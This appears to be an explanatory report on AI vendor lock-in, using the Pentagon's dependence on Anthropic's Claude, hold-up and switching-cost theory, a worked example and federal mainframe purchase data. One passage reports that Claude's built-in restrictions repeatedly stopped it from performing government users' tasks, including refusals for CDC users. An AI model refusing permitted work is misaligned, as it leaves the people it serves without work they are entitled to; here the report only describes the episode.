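# Can a developer or a government still walk away once one AI model is deeply integrated?

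## What does it mean to be able to walk away from an AI model?

Large language models are programs, trained on very large bodies of text, that answer questions, write, analyse documents and, once connected to other software, carry out tasks. A handful of companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models, and a government that wants one usually has to get it from them. The company that trains a model is the developer, and the organisation that uses it is the customer. The developer sets usage limits, which are contract terms or technical safeguards that rule out certain uses.

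In 2025 and early 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. Claude became available in late 2024 on a platform cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American reported that it was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. In February 2026 it was still the only one available there, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran on unclassified systems. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude.

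The word "only" needs some care, because OpenAI's models probably had permission to run on classified networks well before the Pentagon had built much work on them there. Phillips (2025) announced in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models had approval for secret and top-secret work. But according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company at first stayed out of contracts for classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready.

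This situation raises the question of whether Anthropic could keep its usage limits once so large a customer wanted them removed, as the Pentagon did from the autumn of 2025. It also raises the question of whether the Pentagon could drop Claude if it came to regard the model as unsafe. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled the department's leaders realising that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Michael feared an outage or a refusal in the middle of an operation. Whether a developer could cause either depends first on whose computers run the model.

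### How a government obtains a model, and who can stop it

A government can contract directly with the developer. It can rent the model from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing capacity in its own data centres. Or it can buy a larger system into which a contractor, called the integrator, has already built the model.

Under a direct contract, the developer often runs the model itself, and the customer sends requests to it. OpenAI kept much of its control over the model in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI says the model runs only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring that OpenAI operates and can update. A developer that runs the service can also cut it off. *The US government's Anthropic models ban was never about an AI jailbreak* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred non-Americans from using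 two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by shutting both down for every customer before the end of the weekend.

A cloud provider can take away a developer's power to stop its own model at a moment's notice. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon therefore holds that power over models on Bedrock.

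Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through an integrator, Palantir, which builds data systems for defence and intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Palantir was offering Claude inside one of its most strictly vetted systems, hosted on AWS. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) reported that Claude also became part of Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to sort and analyse information. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million over two years, but the department used Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, through partners' platforms.

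Anthropic could not shut Claude down when the department used it through an integrator. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found no evidence that Anthropic could alter the model, turn it off or read what users asked it after handing it to the department or its main contractor. The delivered copy does not change by itself. Updating it requires a whole new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was a purely contractual limit, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. So only the department, or the companies operating its systems, could have turned Claude off overnight.

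The government replies that a developer can restrict a model before delivering it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld by two votes to one the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users on more than one occasion. The California court gave less weight to one such episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the refusals.

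The two sides disagree less about the mechanics than the litigation suggests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the company can influence its models before deployment, and adds that the government then tests every model. The two sides dispute whether this earlier influence endangers the customer. Either way, a model may keep refusing a task long after its developer has lost the ability to switch it off.

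Whichever route the model takes, it needs a security authorisation, the official approval to run on a government network, and a rival without one cannot take over, however good its model is. US agencies grant these authorisations by level. A programme called FedRAMP covers cloud services for unclassified work, the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 extend to controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. Approval also applies to individual services, and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* refers customers to a list of those approved at that level. Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service obtained Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024 and Level 6 in February 2025. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

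### The terms for dependence

Economists and procurement officials have names for the ways in which one party comes to need another. Five of them recur throughout the subject.

A switching cost is everything a customer loses by changing suppliers, including money, time, and capability during the change. Someone who changes banks may pay no fee but still has to redirect their salary and a dozen regular payments, and may miss one.

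Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A family may dislike the company that stores its photographs but stay because moving fifteen years of pictures would take weeks. A satisfied customer with high switching costs is not locked in by this definition, but could become so if it stops being satisfied.

Sole-source dependence is reliance on one supplier with no approved alternative ready for use. A patient is in this position when only one manufacturer is licensed to make their medicine. The solution is a second source, another supplier that is already approved and able to take over. Both conditions matter. OpenAI's models were authorised but had no working deployment, so they gave the Pentagon little to fall back on. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had arranged for eight companies, not including Anthropic, to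 do classified AI work.

An outside option is the best result a party can get if the present relationship ends. For an employee asking for a raise, it may be a written job offer from another firm. For a customer, it may be switching to another supplier or going back to doing the work by hand. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The official was describing a weak outside option, even though the Pentagon had a reason to play that weakness down. Anthropic's outside option was its business with its other customers.

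Leverage is the power to obtain favorable terms because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. A builder who has torn out half a kitchen can ask the owner for more money. But if the builder needs the final payment to cover this month's wages, the owner may have the leverage instead. A customer's high switching costs therefore do not prove that the supplier has leverage, because the supplier might lose even more.

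### The layers of deep integration

An AI model is deeply integrated when workflows, software, security approvals and staff habits all depend on that particular model. Each of these has its own switching cost, and some can change much faster than others.

- The model itself. A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another is simple, in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*
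- Prompts and workflows, that is, the written instructions and routines that people have adjusted by trial and error to suit one model.
- Agents and connected software. An agent is a program in which the model takes a series of actions by itself, using other software. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the first five months.
- Security authorisation, which the replacement needs before it touches a classified system.
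- Staff habits, including knowledge of which answers deserve a second look.
- Contracts, both with the developer and with every contractor whose product has the model somewhere inside it.

The estimate for the first layer comes from an anonymous source close to a company that benefits if customers believe its platform can take any model. It is still plausible, but it covers only that layer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. So a technician who says a swap takes minutes and a programme manager who asks for half a year may both be right.

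Staff habits also carry a safety risk. Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to leave too much judgement to a machine, and expects somewhat more of it early in a change of model. Users will look for the mistakes Claude used to make, while the new model makes different ones. A customer that leaves a model for safety reasons therefore faces extra risk for a time with the next one.

Integration can also be wide without reaching every layer. According to Kahn, Claude worked on the classified networks in March 2026 more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent, and was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. The Pentagon then probably depended more on workflows, approvals and habits built around Claude than on software acting by itself. Customers that hand whole tasks to agents will have more to rebuild if they leave.

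### Refusing a use, ending supply, ceasing to use

"Walking away" from an AI model can mean three things. The developer can refuse a particular use while still supplying the model for everything else, the developer can stop supplying it altogether, or the customer can stop using it. Even if the law permits each of these, the developer or customer may find it too expensive or disruptive to do.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow some uses of Claude. The department wanted a contract clause that would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. No law required Anthropic to sign, but the Pentagon excluded it from its supply chain for refusing. The D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion in September 2026, a month after a California court had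 struck down a parallel measure as unlawful retaliation.

Ending supply is a much bigger step. Anthropic said publicly that it had instead offered a transition period, in which it would keep providing its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the department needed to move to another supplier. Developers can reserve a right to leave. OpenAI, for example, says that it could terminate its own Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. But a government can resist in ways that an ordinary customer can't. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and had earlier warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel supply without the restrictions. On the integrator's route, a developer also faces a practical obstacle. If it stops cooperating, the customer loses new versions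 and engineering help but can, at least at first, keep running its existing copy of the model.

A customer's right to stop using a model is the least disputed part of this subject. US agencies may end a contract for convenience when that serves the government's interest, or for cause after a breach. They may also negotiate a subcontractor out of a larger contract, which matters when the model is part of another company's product. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the Pentagon's freedom to choose its contractors. How quickly an agency can stop depends on how the model is built into its systems. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, immediately suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. The Pentagon took until October, about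 two months longer than it had planned, as 정 reported.

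## In theory, who gains leverage when a customer comes to depend on one supplier?

Dependence can give leverage to either side. A supplier can threaten to cut off a dependent customer. But the supplier has often spent money on that customer that it could not earn back elsewhere, and the customer can exploit this. A sociologist described the underlying relation in 1962, and economists have studied the problem closely since the 1970s, using examples such as printing presses and car bodies. Their arguments apply fairly well to AI models, provided one accounts for the months it takes to replace a deeply integrated model, during which the customer still has to use something.

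### Hold-up

A firm that makes an investment worth much more inside one relationship than outside it gives the other party leverage. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. The owner of a press installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 to run the press and $4,000 towards its purchase. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner has already paid for the press, so does best to accept. Economists call this hold-up, and the most the publisher can take is $2,000 a day, the difference between the agreed price and the second publisher's offer.

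The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tonight's sales, so an owner who invents a breakdown or a jump in maintenance costs may well get a higher rent. The owner can even threaten to remove the press. Doing so would break the contract, and a court might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues consider the threat credible because even a very short stoppage is expensive for the publisher. They use the same point to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Books are less urgent to print, and a press anywhere in the country can print them.

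For an AI model, the customer's specific investments are the prompts, connected software, approvals and habits built around it. The developer has some too. It may have trained a special version for government work and put its staff through months of vetting, neither of which is much use for serving a customer such as a supermarket chain. The customer resembles the newspaper if its work can't wait, as when an agency sorts intelligence reports during an operation, and the book publisher if it can, as when an agency drafts training manuals.

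A contract that protects one side from hold-up can expose the other to it. Klein and colleagues give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors wanted Fisher to invest in machinery for closed metal bodies, so it promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand then rose steeply. General Motors came to think the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. In 1926 General Motors bought the rest of Fisher. Few customers could buy a frontier AI developer, so most have to rely on contracts. A promise of uninterrupted supply, or an all-lawful-uses term like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, would protect the customer but expose the developer, much as the 1919 promise exposed General Motors.

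The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that many suppliers may compete for a contract, but the winner and the customer then make investments that suit only each other, so the winner has few serious rivals at renewal. He called this the "fundamental transformation". In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he added that some of the dependence is there from the outset and some grows during the contract, as people learn by doing. A customer can therefore become deeply integrated without anyone deciding that it should.

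Williamson expects the two parties to haggle from then on, rather than one of them simply winning. Both would gain from adapting their arrangement when circumstances change, but each wants the larger share of the gain, so they argue at length or never propose the change. According to Williamson, the problem would disappear if the parties could write a contract for every contingency, if they could rely on each other to cooperate in good faith, or if their investments were just as useful elsewhere. The first condition is hard to meet in AI contracts because models gain abilities so quickly that neither side can list in advance the uses it will later want to allow or forbid.

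In his lecture, Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of this body of theory by 2006 and describes them as broadly favourable. But the theory mainly predicts which goods and services firms buy from outside and which they make themselves. Success on that question doesn't show that a supplier can impose its terms on a dependent government.

### Competition before and after lock-in

A supplier that expects to profit from a locked-in customer has a reason to offer that customer a bargain at the start. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out a simple model of this in which two identical suppliers compete for one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Supplying the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching suppliers costs the customer s, and neither supplier can commit in advance to a second-period price.

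In the second period, the rival can charge no less than its cost, c₂, so the present supplier charges just under c₂ plus the switching cost, s. Both suppliers expect this, so in the first period they compete for the customer until the price falls to s below that period's cost, or c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as it would have paid without a switching cost. If supply costs 10 in each period and switching costs 3, the customer pays 7 and then 13.

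In this model, the supplier's later advantage can't exceed the switching cost, and the supplier compensates the customer for it in advance. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that in practice early competition often fails to return all of the later profit to customers, and they think switching costs are, on balance, more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

The simple version of the theory probably fits usage limits even less well than it fits prices. A customer can compare two prices on the day it signs, but it can't easily judge how much a limit will matter before it knows what it will want the AI model to do. Still, the theory suggests that a customer should bargain over limits before it integrates, while rivals are still bidding.

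### Dependence in both directions

In sociology the standard account of leverage comes from Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, counting the expense and effort of switching. A home builder who badly wants a loan and knows only one lender depends heavily on that lender, but would depend on it less if a second lender opened across the street. The lender's dependence on the builder works the same way, so its need for borrowers also matters. Emerson therefore objects to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom.

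Power in this sense is a potential, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. Years of smooth dealing between a developer and a government are therefore weak evidence of which would win a dispute.

Emerson also argues that lopsided relations are unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its power and the weaker party then tries to restore the balance. The weaker party can do so in four ways:

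- It can want less of what the other provides. An agency might use the model for fewer tasks.
- It can cultivate other sources, such as a rival developer.
- It can make the other party value the relationship more, through prestige or money. A bigger contract would do this.
- It can reduce the other party's alternatives, typically by joining with others who deal with that party. Several agencies might negotiate as one buyer.

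The weaker party may also grow less bothered by the stronger party's demands, which Emerson calls cost reduction. An agency may conclude that it never needed the forbidden use, and a developer under pressure may conclude that its limit was not so important. This does not change the balance of power, and the next demand may be harder to accept.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change things without leaving). In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach turns this distinction into a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Members lose something by leaving, and leaders can prevent them from leaving by choosing a different policy. Voice is the capacity to take part in setting that policy. Members also give something up to have voice, but it earns them a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. If we treat a developer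 as the leaders and a customer as the members, the customer will usually ask the developer to remove a limit before leaving. How seriously the developer takes the request depends on what it would lose if the customer left, and on whether it believes the customer could leave.

### A worked example over 24 months

Suppose a government agency expects to use an AI model for 24 months. The numbers below are hypothetical and in arbitrary units, and each value is what remains after the agency pays its supplier.

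The present model, with its usage limits, is worth 10 a month to the agency. A rival model is worth 9.5, or 10.5 if its developer imposes no limits. Switching costs 1 and takes no time if integration is shallow, but costs 6 and takes six months if it is deep. If the present developer stops supply during those months, the agency falls back on older software and manual work, worth 4 a month.

| What the agency does | Calculation | Total | Compared with accepting the limits |
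|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the limits | 24 × 10 | 240 | 0 |
| Leaves under shallow integration | 24 × 10.5 − 1 | 251 | +11 |
| Leaves under deep integration; developer cuts supply at once | 6 × 4 + 18 × 10.5 − 6 | 207 | −33 |
| Leaves under deep integration; supply continues for six months | 6 × 10 + 18 × 10.5 − 6 | 243 | +3 |

In this example, the agency leaves and is better off if integration is shallow. If integration is deep, it still leaves as long as the old model keeps running while it prepares the new one. It gives in only if the developer can cut off supply at once, so dependence gives the developer leverage only in that case.

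The algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let T be the months of use ahead, d the months that switching takes and S the switching cost. Let v be the monthly value of the present model, r that of the rival, b the monthly value of having no limits and f that of the fallback. If supply continues, leaving yields

(T − d)(r + b − v) − S = 18 × 0.5 − 6 = +3.

If the developer cuts off supply at once, the agency also loses the gap in value between the model and the fallback, multiplied by the time the switch takes, or d(v − f). This loss is 6 × 6 = 36, six times the switching cost s. Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model has no such term because a customer who pays s gets its new supplier immediately.

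The result depends on the numbers. If switching cost more than 9, the agency would accept the limits even with six months of continued supply. It would also accept them if it expected to use the model for less than 18 months in all, because it would have too little time to recover the expense. A developer can therefore hold on to a customer through switching costs alone, but only if the customer loses little by accepting its limits.

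We can measure the developer's leverage by how large b, the monthly burden of its limits on the agency, would have to be before the agency left. Under shallow integration, the agency puts up with a burden of up to 0.54. Deep integration raises that threshold to 0.83 if supply continues and to 2.83 if the developer can stop at once, so most of the leverage comes from the developer's ability to stop suddenly.

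A developer does not always gain leverage when a customer comes to depend on its model, as the Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir illustrates. The leverage goes to whichever company controls the service, and that company may not care about the limits the developer sets.

On the same figures, a customer has reason to try voice before exit. If freedom from limits is also worth 1 a month on the present model, the agency gains 24 over the whole period by persuading the developer to drop the limits, without switching. That is more than it would gain from any way of leaving. The agency can credibly back its request with a threat to leave if leaving would yield +11 or +3, but hardly if it would yield −33.

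### When to drop an unsafe model

Now suppose the agency comes to think its model is unsafe. Limits are no longer the issue, so the bonus of 1 disappears and the rival is worth 9.5 a month. The current model causes expected harm of h a month, which is the possible damage multiplied by its monthly probability. A 1% chance each month of losing 100 gives an h of 1.

Over 24 months, a deeply integrated agency can expect the following:

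- staying: 24(10 − h) = 240 − 24h
- phasing the model out over six months: 6(10 − h) + 18 × 9.5 − 6 = 225 − 6h
- stopping at once: 6 × 4 + 18 × 9.5 − 6 = 189

A phase-out beats staying when h is above 0.83 (18h > 15). Stopping at once beats a phase-out only when h is above 6. A shallowly integrated agency would get 24 × 9.5 − 1 = 227 from leaving immediately, so it leaves once h exceeds 0.54.

In general terms, a deeply integrated customer should begin a phase-out when

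h > v − r + S/(T − d)

and should stop at once when

h > v − f.

The switching cost does not appear in the second condition because the customer pays it whether it leaves slowly or quickly. Whether the customer stops immediately depends on how bad the fallback is. If its older methods were worth 8 a month instead of 4, the agency would stop at once when h passed 2.

Entrenchment therefore mainly delays departure. When h is 2, both kinds of agency decide to leave, but the deeply integrated one bears 12 units of expected harm while it does so. Deep integration prevents an agency from leaving only in the narrow range where h is between 0.54 and 0.83. That range widens when the agency plans over a shorter period. With nine months of use left, the threshold for starting a phase-out rises from 0.83 to 2.5. An agency that always expects to replace the whole system next year may therefore never start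 one.

An agency that ruled out a gradual exit would also do worse. If its only choices were to stop at once or continue for the full 24 months, it would continue unless h exceeded about 2.1. A rule that permits only immediate stops could therefore keep a moderately dangerous model in service longer than a rule that allows a phase-out.

The thresholds of 0.54 and 0.83 are the same as for usage limits, because a defect that costs the customer 0.7 a month gives it as much reason to leave as a limit that costs the same amount. Switching costs that help a developer keep its limits will therefore also help keep an unsafe model in use.

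Two factors raise the thresholds in practice. The rival model may also be unsafe, in which case only the difference in harm between the two models is a reason to leave. Much of the harm may also fall on people other than the customer. An agency that gives such harm half its true weight would start a phase-out only when h reached 1.67, and would stop using the model immediately only when h reached 12.

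### What the example leaves out

The developer needs customers too. Suppose it earns 2 a month from the agency. If it cuts supply as soon as the agency announces its departure, instead of serving out the six months, it loses 12 and the agency loses 36. The developer can do more damage than it suffers, but by then the agency has already decided to leave, so the developer would gain nothing by cutting supply. The agency may therefore reasonably doubt a threat to do so. Klein and colleagues write in a footnote that ending a relationship can hurt both parties, but that it may still be rational to make the other side believe one would do it, because the belief prevents cheating.

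The threat can work even if the agency thinks the developer probably won't carry it out. If the agency puts the chance of a sudden cut-off at q, leaving yields 3 − 36q on average, which is negative once q exceeds one in twelve, or about 8%. So a developer that would almost certainly keep supplying might still get its way against a cautious agency.

Enforcing its limits once may help or hurt a developer's reputation. Other customers may take the limits more seriously, but they may also go elsewhere after watching the developer abandon a customer in the middle of its work. Klein and colleagues regard the loss of future business as a major reason why firms keep their word when a contract is vague or expensive to enforce. They add that this incentive fails if both sides know a deal will be their last, unless a wider reputation is at stake.

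A cut-off is harder to carry out when it would harm third parties. If the agency uses the model to dispatch ambulances or warn soldiers of an attack, a sudden stop injures people outside the dispute. A developer that set its limits out of concern for safety will be especially reluctant to cause such injuries, and the agency knows it. Deeper integration thus makes a cut-off more damaging but less likely. The developer's leverage may well be greatest at some middle level of integration, where losing the model is expensive but injures nobody. A developer may still cut the agency off if it believes the forbidden use would itself kill people.

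Unlike a newspaper publisher, a government can also order the developer to keep supplying, which moves the agency from −33 to +3 in the example, and can punish a refusal by shutting the developer out of other public contracts. The developer then has to weigh its limits against that penalty as well as the lost sales. Courts and public opinion restrain a government to some extent, which weakens its threats. Officials may see compulsion as protecting the public from a private company's veto over lawful policy, while the developer may see it as hold-up by a party that also makes the rules. The theory of leverage doesn't settle which of them ought to prevail.

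Such tactics can discourage later investment. Klein and colleagues observe that parties who fear hold-up make fewer specialised investments to avoid being locked in, and they cite private investment in politically unstable countries as an obvious example. By the same logic, a developer that expects a government to rewrite its terms may invest less in models and staff that only that government can use.

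Finally, a customer that notices its dependence has a reason to end it. In Klein and colleagues' example, the publisher may pay for standby printing facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money. In Emerson's account, the weaker party likewise looks for other sources. In the worked example, suppose the deeply integrated agency could keep a rival ready and so switch on the shallow terms, at a cost of 1 and without delay. If the agency could count on six months of continued supply, that readiness would be worth 8, because leaving would yield +11 instead of +3. If the developer could cut supply at once, the readiness would be worth 11, because the agency would otherwise have to accept the limits. The customer therefore has the most reason to pay for a second source when its supplier poses the greatest threat. A developer can perhaps use the threat of a sudden stop only once, because the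 customer will then work to make it harmless.

### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, the record of governments and their suppliers should show certain patterns.

1. Governments should buy again from their present supplier more often than price and quality alone would explain, especially where their existing software will not run on a rival's system.
2. The time it takes to leave an AI model should depend on how deeply the customer has integrated it. An office that uses the model as a chat tool should manage within days. One with connected software and security approvals should need months.
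3. A developer that cannot stop its model suddenly should gain little from the customer's dependence, and the customer should prefer a phased departure to accepting limits that it finds costly. If the customer gives way and stays because it fears losing the model, that would count against the worked example.
4. Suppliers that do enforce limits on a government should mostly be ones that run the service themselves and can afford to lose the revenue. They should seldom cut off a system on which bystanders' lives depend.
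5. Customers that find a system unsafe should usually phase it out, and keep using it in the meantime. Immediate stops should be rare except where the expected harm is very large or the fallback is good.
6. After a supplier threatens to stop, or a dispute makes the dependence obvious, customers should start paying for alternatives that they had previously thought too expensive.

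## How strongly have governments been tied to their earlier computer suppliers?

The US government has bought computers in large numbers since the 1960s. Researchers can use its records to test the prediction that agencies buy again from their current supplier more often than price and quality would explain. The best evidence concerns mainframes, the large central computers that agencies used to keep records, process cheques and run calculations. Software written for one manufacturer's mainframe generally would not run on another's, so an agency that changed supplier had to convert its programs and retrain its staff.

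### Federal mainframe purchases, 1972 to 1983

In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), the economist Shane Greenstein counted 2,282 federal acquisitions of ordinary commercial mainframes between 1972 and 1983. He worked out which office had acquired which machine by comparing the government's equipment inventories from one year to the next. He left out machines designed specially for the government so that he could compare federal buyers with private firms doing much the same work.

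Government offices that had machines from only one supplier often bought from it again. Honeywell won 84% of the next purchases by offices that had only its machines, Sperry-Univac 73%, Burroughs 60%, IBM 56% and Control Data 46%. IBM's figure is odd because, in surveys of private firms during the same period, about 90% of its customers stayed with it, against 60% to 80% for its rivals.

One explanation was political. Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the General Services Administration (GSA) supervised large computer purchases. Many people in federal computing believed that the law's sponsor, Representative Jack Brooks, wanted agencies to buy from IBM's competitors, and that his committee delayed orders for IBM equipment whenever it could.

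To separate the possible causes, Greenstein used a statistical model called a multinomial logit. It gives each supplier j a score, uⱼ, for each purchase, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j wins) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

The score depends on whether the supplier had already sold the office a mainframe, or any equipment at all, and on how much the office had invested in that supplier's machines. It also depends on features of the purchase, such as the size of the new system and whether the buyer was, say, the Army or a civilian agency. The main estimates cover 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers by offices that had previously bought mainframes from at most one supplier.

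In the fullest version of the model, a supplier other than IBM scored 2.84 higher if the office already had one of its mainframes, which multiplied its odds of winning by about 17. A supplier with a 20% chance of winning at an office without its machines would have about an 80% chance at an office that had one. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a multiplier anywhere from about 6 to 50, but even the low end is a large advantage.

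Whether an office already had a supplier's equipment mattered much more than how much it had. Once Greenstein treated IBM separately, neither the money an office had spent with a supplier nor the computing capacity it had bought did much to predict its next choice. He suggests one would expect this if most switching costs are one-time set-up costs, such as establishing an operating system and training staff. If AI models resemble mainframes in this respect, a customer becomes tied to a developer with its first serious deployment, well before the model has spread through the organisation. The comparison may not hold for agents, since each new one adds software that somebody would have to rebuild after a switch.

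### IBM's incompatible machines

IBM's weak record with federal buyers had a technical cause and possibly a political one. In the early 1960s, many agencies bought machines from IBM's 1400 series. IBM then replaced these with the 360 and 370 families, which could not run the old software directly. IBM supplied a program that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised agencies to redesign their systems instead of relying on it. An agency with a 1400 therefore faced a conversion whether it stayed with IBM or left.

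Greenstein added a variable for offices that already had an IBM 360 or 370. The table combines his estimates to show how an existing mainframe affected its supplier's chances of winning the office's next order, other things being equal.

| Mainframe already in the office | Change in the supplier's score | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| From a supplier other than IBM | 2.84 | 17 |
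| IBM 360 or 370 | 2.84 − 3.31 + 2.36 = 1.89 | 6.6 |
| Another IBM machine only | 2.84 − 3.31 = −0.47 | 0.6 |

After controlling for the other variables, Greenstein concludes that an installed IBM System/360 or 370 helped IBM about as much as an existing machine helped its rivals, and that an older IBM machine gave the company no advantage. He thinks incompatibility and biased procedures probably both hurt IBM, but incompatibility may have hurt it more. The published version, *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein 1993), reaches the same conclusion and describes the result as possibly the first econometric measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

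A supplier can weaken its own hold on a customer by releasing a new product that breaks what the customer built on the old one. Staying then costs the customer nearly as much as leaving, so rivals can compete on nearly equal terms. An AI developer that retires a model may give its customers the same chance to switch.

### Why repeat purchases do not prove lock-in

An office may return to its supplier because leaving would be expensive, or because it likes the product. A family that has bought four cars of the same make, for example, may face little or no switching cost. Labour economists have the same difficulty separating causes when they study unemployment. People who are out of work one year are more likely to be out of work the next, but this may be because unemployment damaged their prospects or because their prospects were already poor.

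Greenstein gives three explanations that fit a high rate of repeat purchases equally well. Conversion costs may be high and decide most purchases. They may be low, with agencies continuing to prefer the same supplier for reasons the data do not record. Or they may be high but have little influence, because overseers make agencies disregard them, and agencies still buy from the same supplier because they prefer it. He says that no study of this kind can measure the degree of lock-in directly.

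The comparison between IBM's machines is more informative than the loyalty rates because both groups of offices had chosen IBM before. If they had returned only because they liked IBM, the owners of older machines should have returned too. Offices still using a 1400 in the 1970s probably differed in other ways from those with a 370, but this would explain the result only if IBM's later models also met the needs of the 370 offices especially well. That is possible, but compatibility is the simpler explanation.

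Switching costs therefore probably influenced federal purchases. The 17-fold advantage overstates their effect because it also includes satisfaction with the supplier. But the data cover only completed mainframe purchases, so they leave out any office that was so dependent on its old machine that it kept it and bought nothing.

### Deciding whether to hold a competition

A supplier's advantage can begin before any bidding, because an agency may buy from one chosen supplier without holding a competition (sole-sourcing). Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, examined what predicted whether an agency buying a mainframe would sole-source it or seek competitive bids. The value of the purchase and the extent of competition among suppliers were important influences. Long experience with the present supplier and experience with IBM also helped predict the choice.

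An agency's history with a supplier was thus linked to how it bought as well as what it bought. This is consistent with lock-in, but also with an agency sensibly avoiding the expense of a competition when it already knows who will win.

Agencies can also narrow an open competition by writing requirements that few suppliers can meet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at mainframe purchases by eight agencies between 1986 and 1989. According to GAO's *Competitiveness of Federal Computer Procurements* (1990), more than 80% of these purchases required compatibility with existing systems, and almost 60% required compatibility with a single vendor. Even then, more than one company could sometimes bid, because companies such as Amdahl sold near-duplicates of IBM's machines. Requiring compatibility with one supplier's technology restricts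 competition much less when other companies can copy its interface.

Limited competition continued after the mainframe era. According to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers studied about 7,000 federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications from 2004 to 2015 and found that the government did not use full and open competition for more than two-thirds of them. This share does not measure lock-in, because some laws reserve contracts for particular kinds of firm and agencies may also limit competition when a need is urgent.

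### Why a buyer may gain by ignoring switching costs

In the late 1970s federal agencies complained that GSA was comparing bids without properly counting the cost of converting their software. GAO supported them in 1980, after studying six purchases and concluding that counting these costs would have changed the winner in two. The complaint seems obviously right, because an agency that accepts a bid $1 million lower still spends more overall if conversion costs $2 million.

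Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, show that the complaint overlooks how suppliers respond. If the current supplier knows the buyer will add the switching cost to every rival's bid, it can raise its own price by that amount and still win. If it knows the buyer will ignore the switching cost, it has to match its rivals' bids.

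The paper's model has two suppliers of equivalent machines, one with lower costs. Suppose it costs that supplier 100 to provide a system and the other 110, and that changing suppliers costs an office 20. The winner of each contract charges just under the price at which it would lose.

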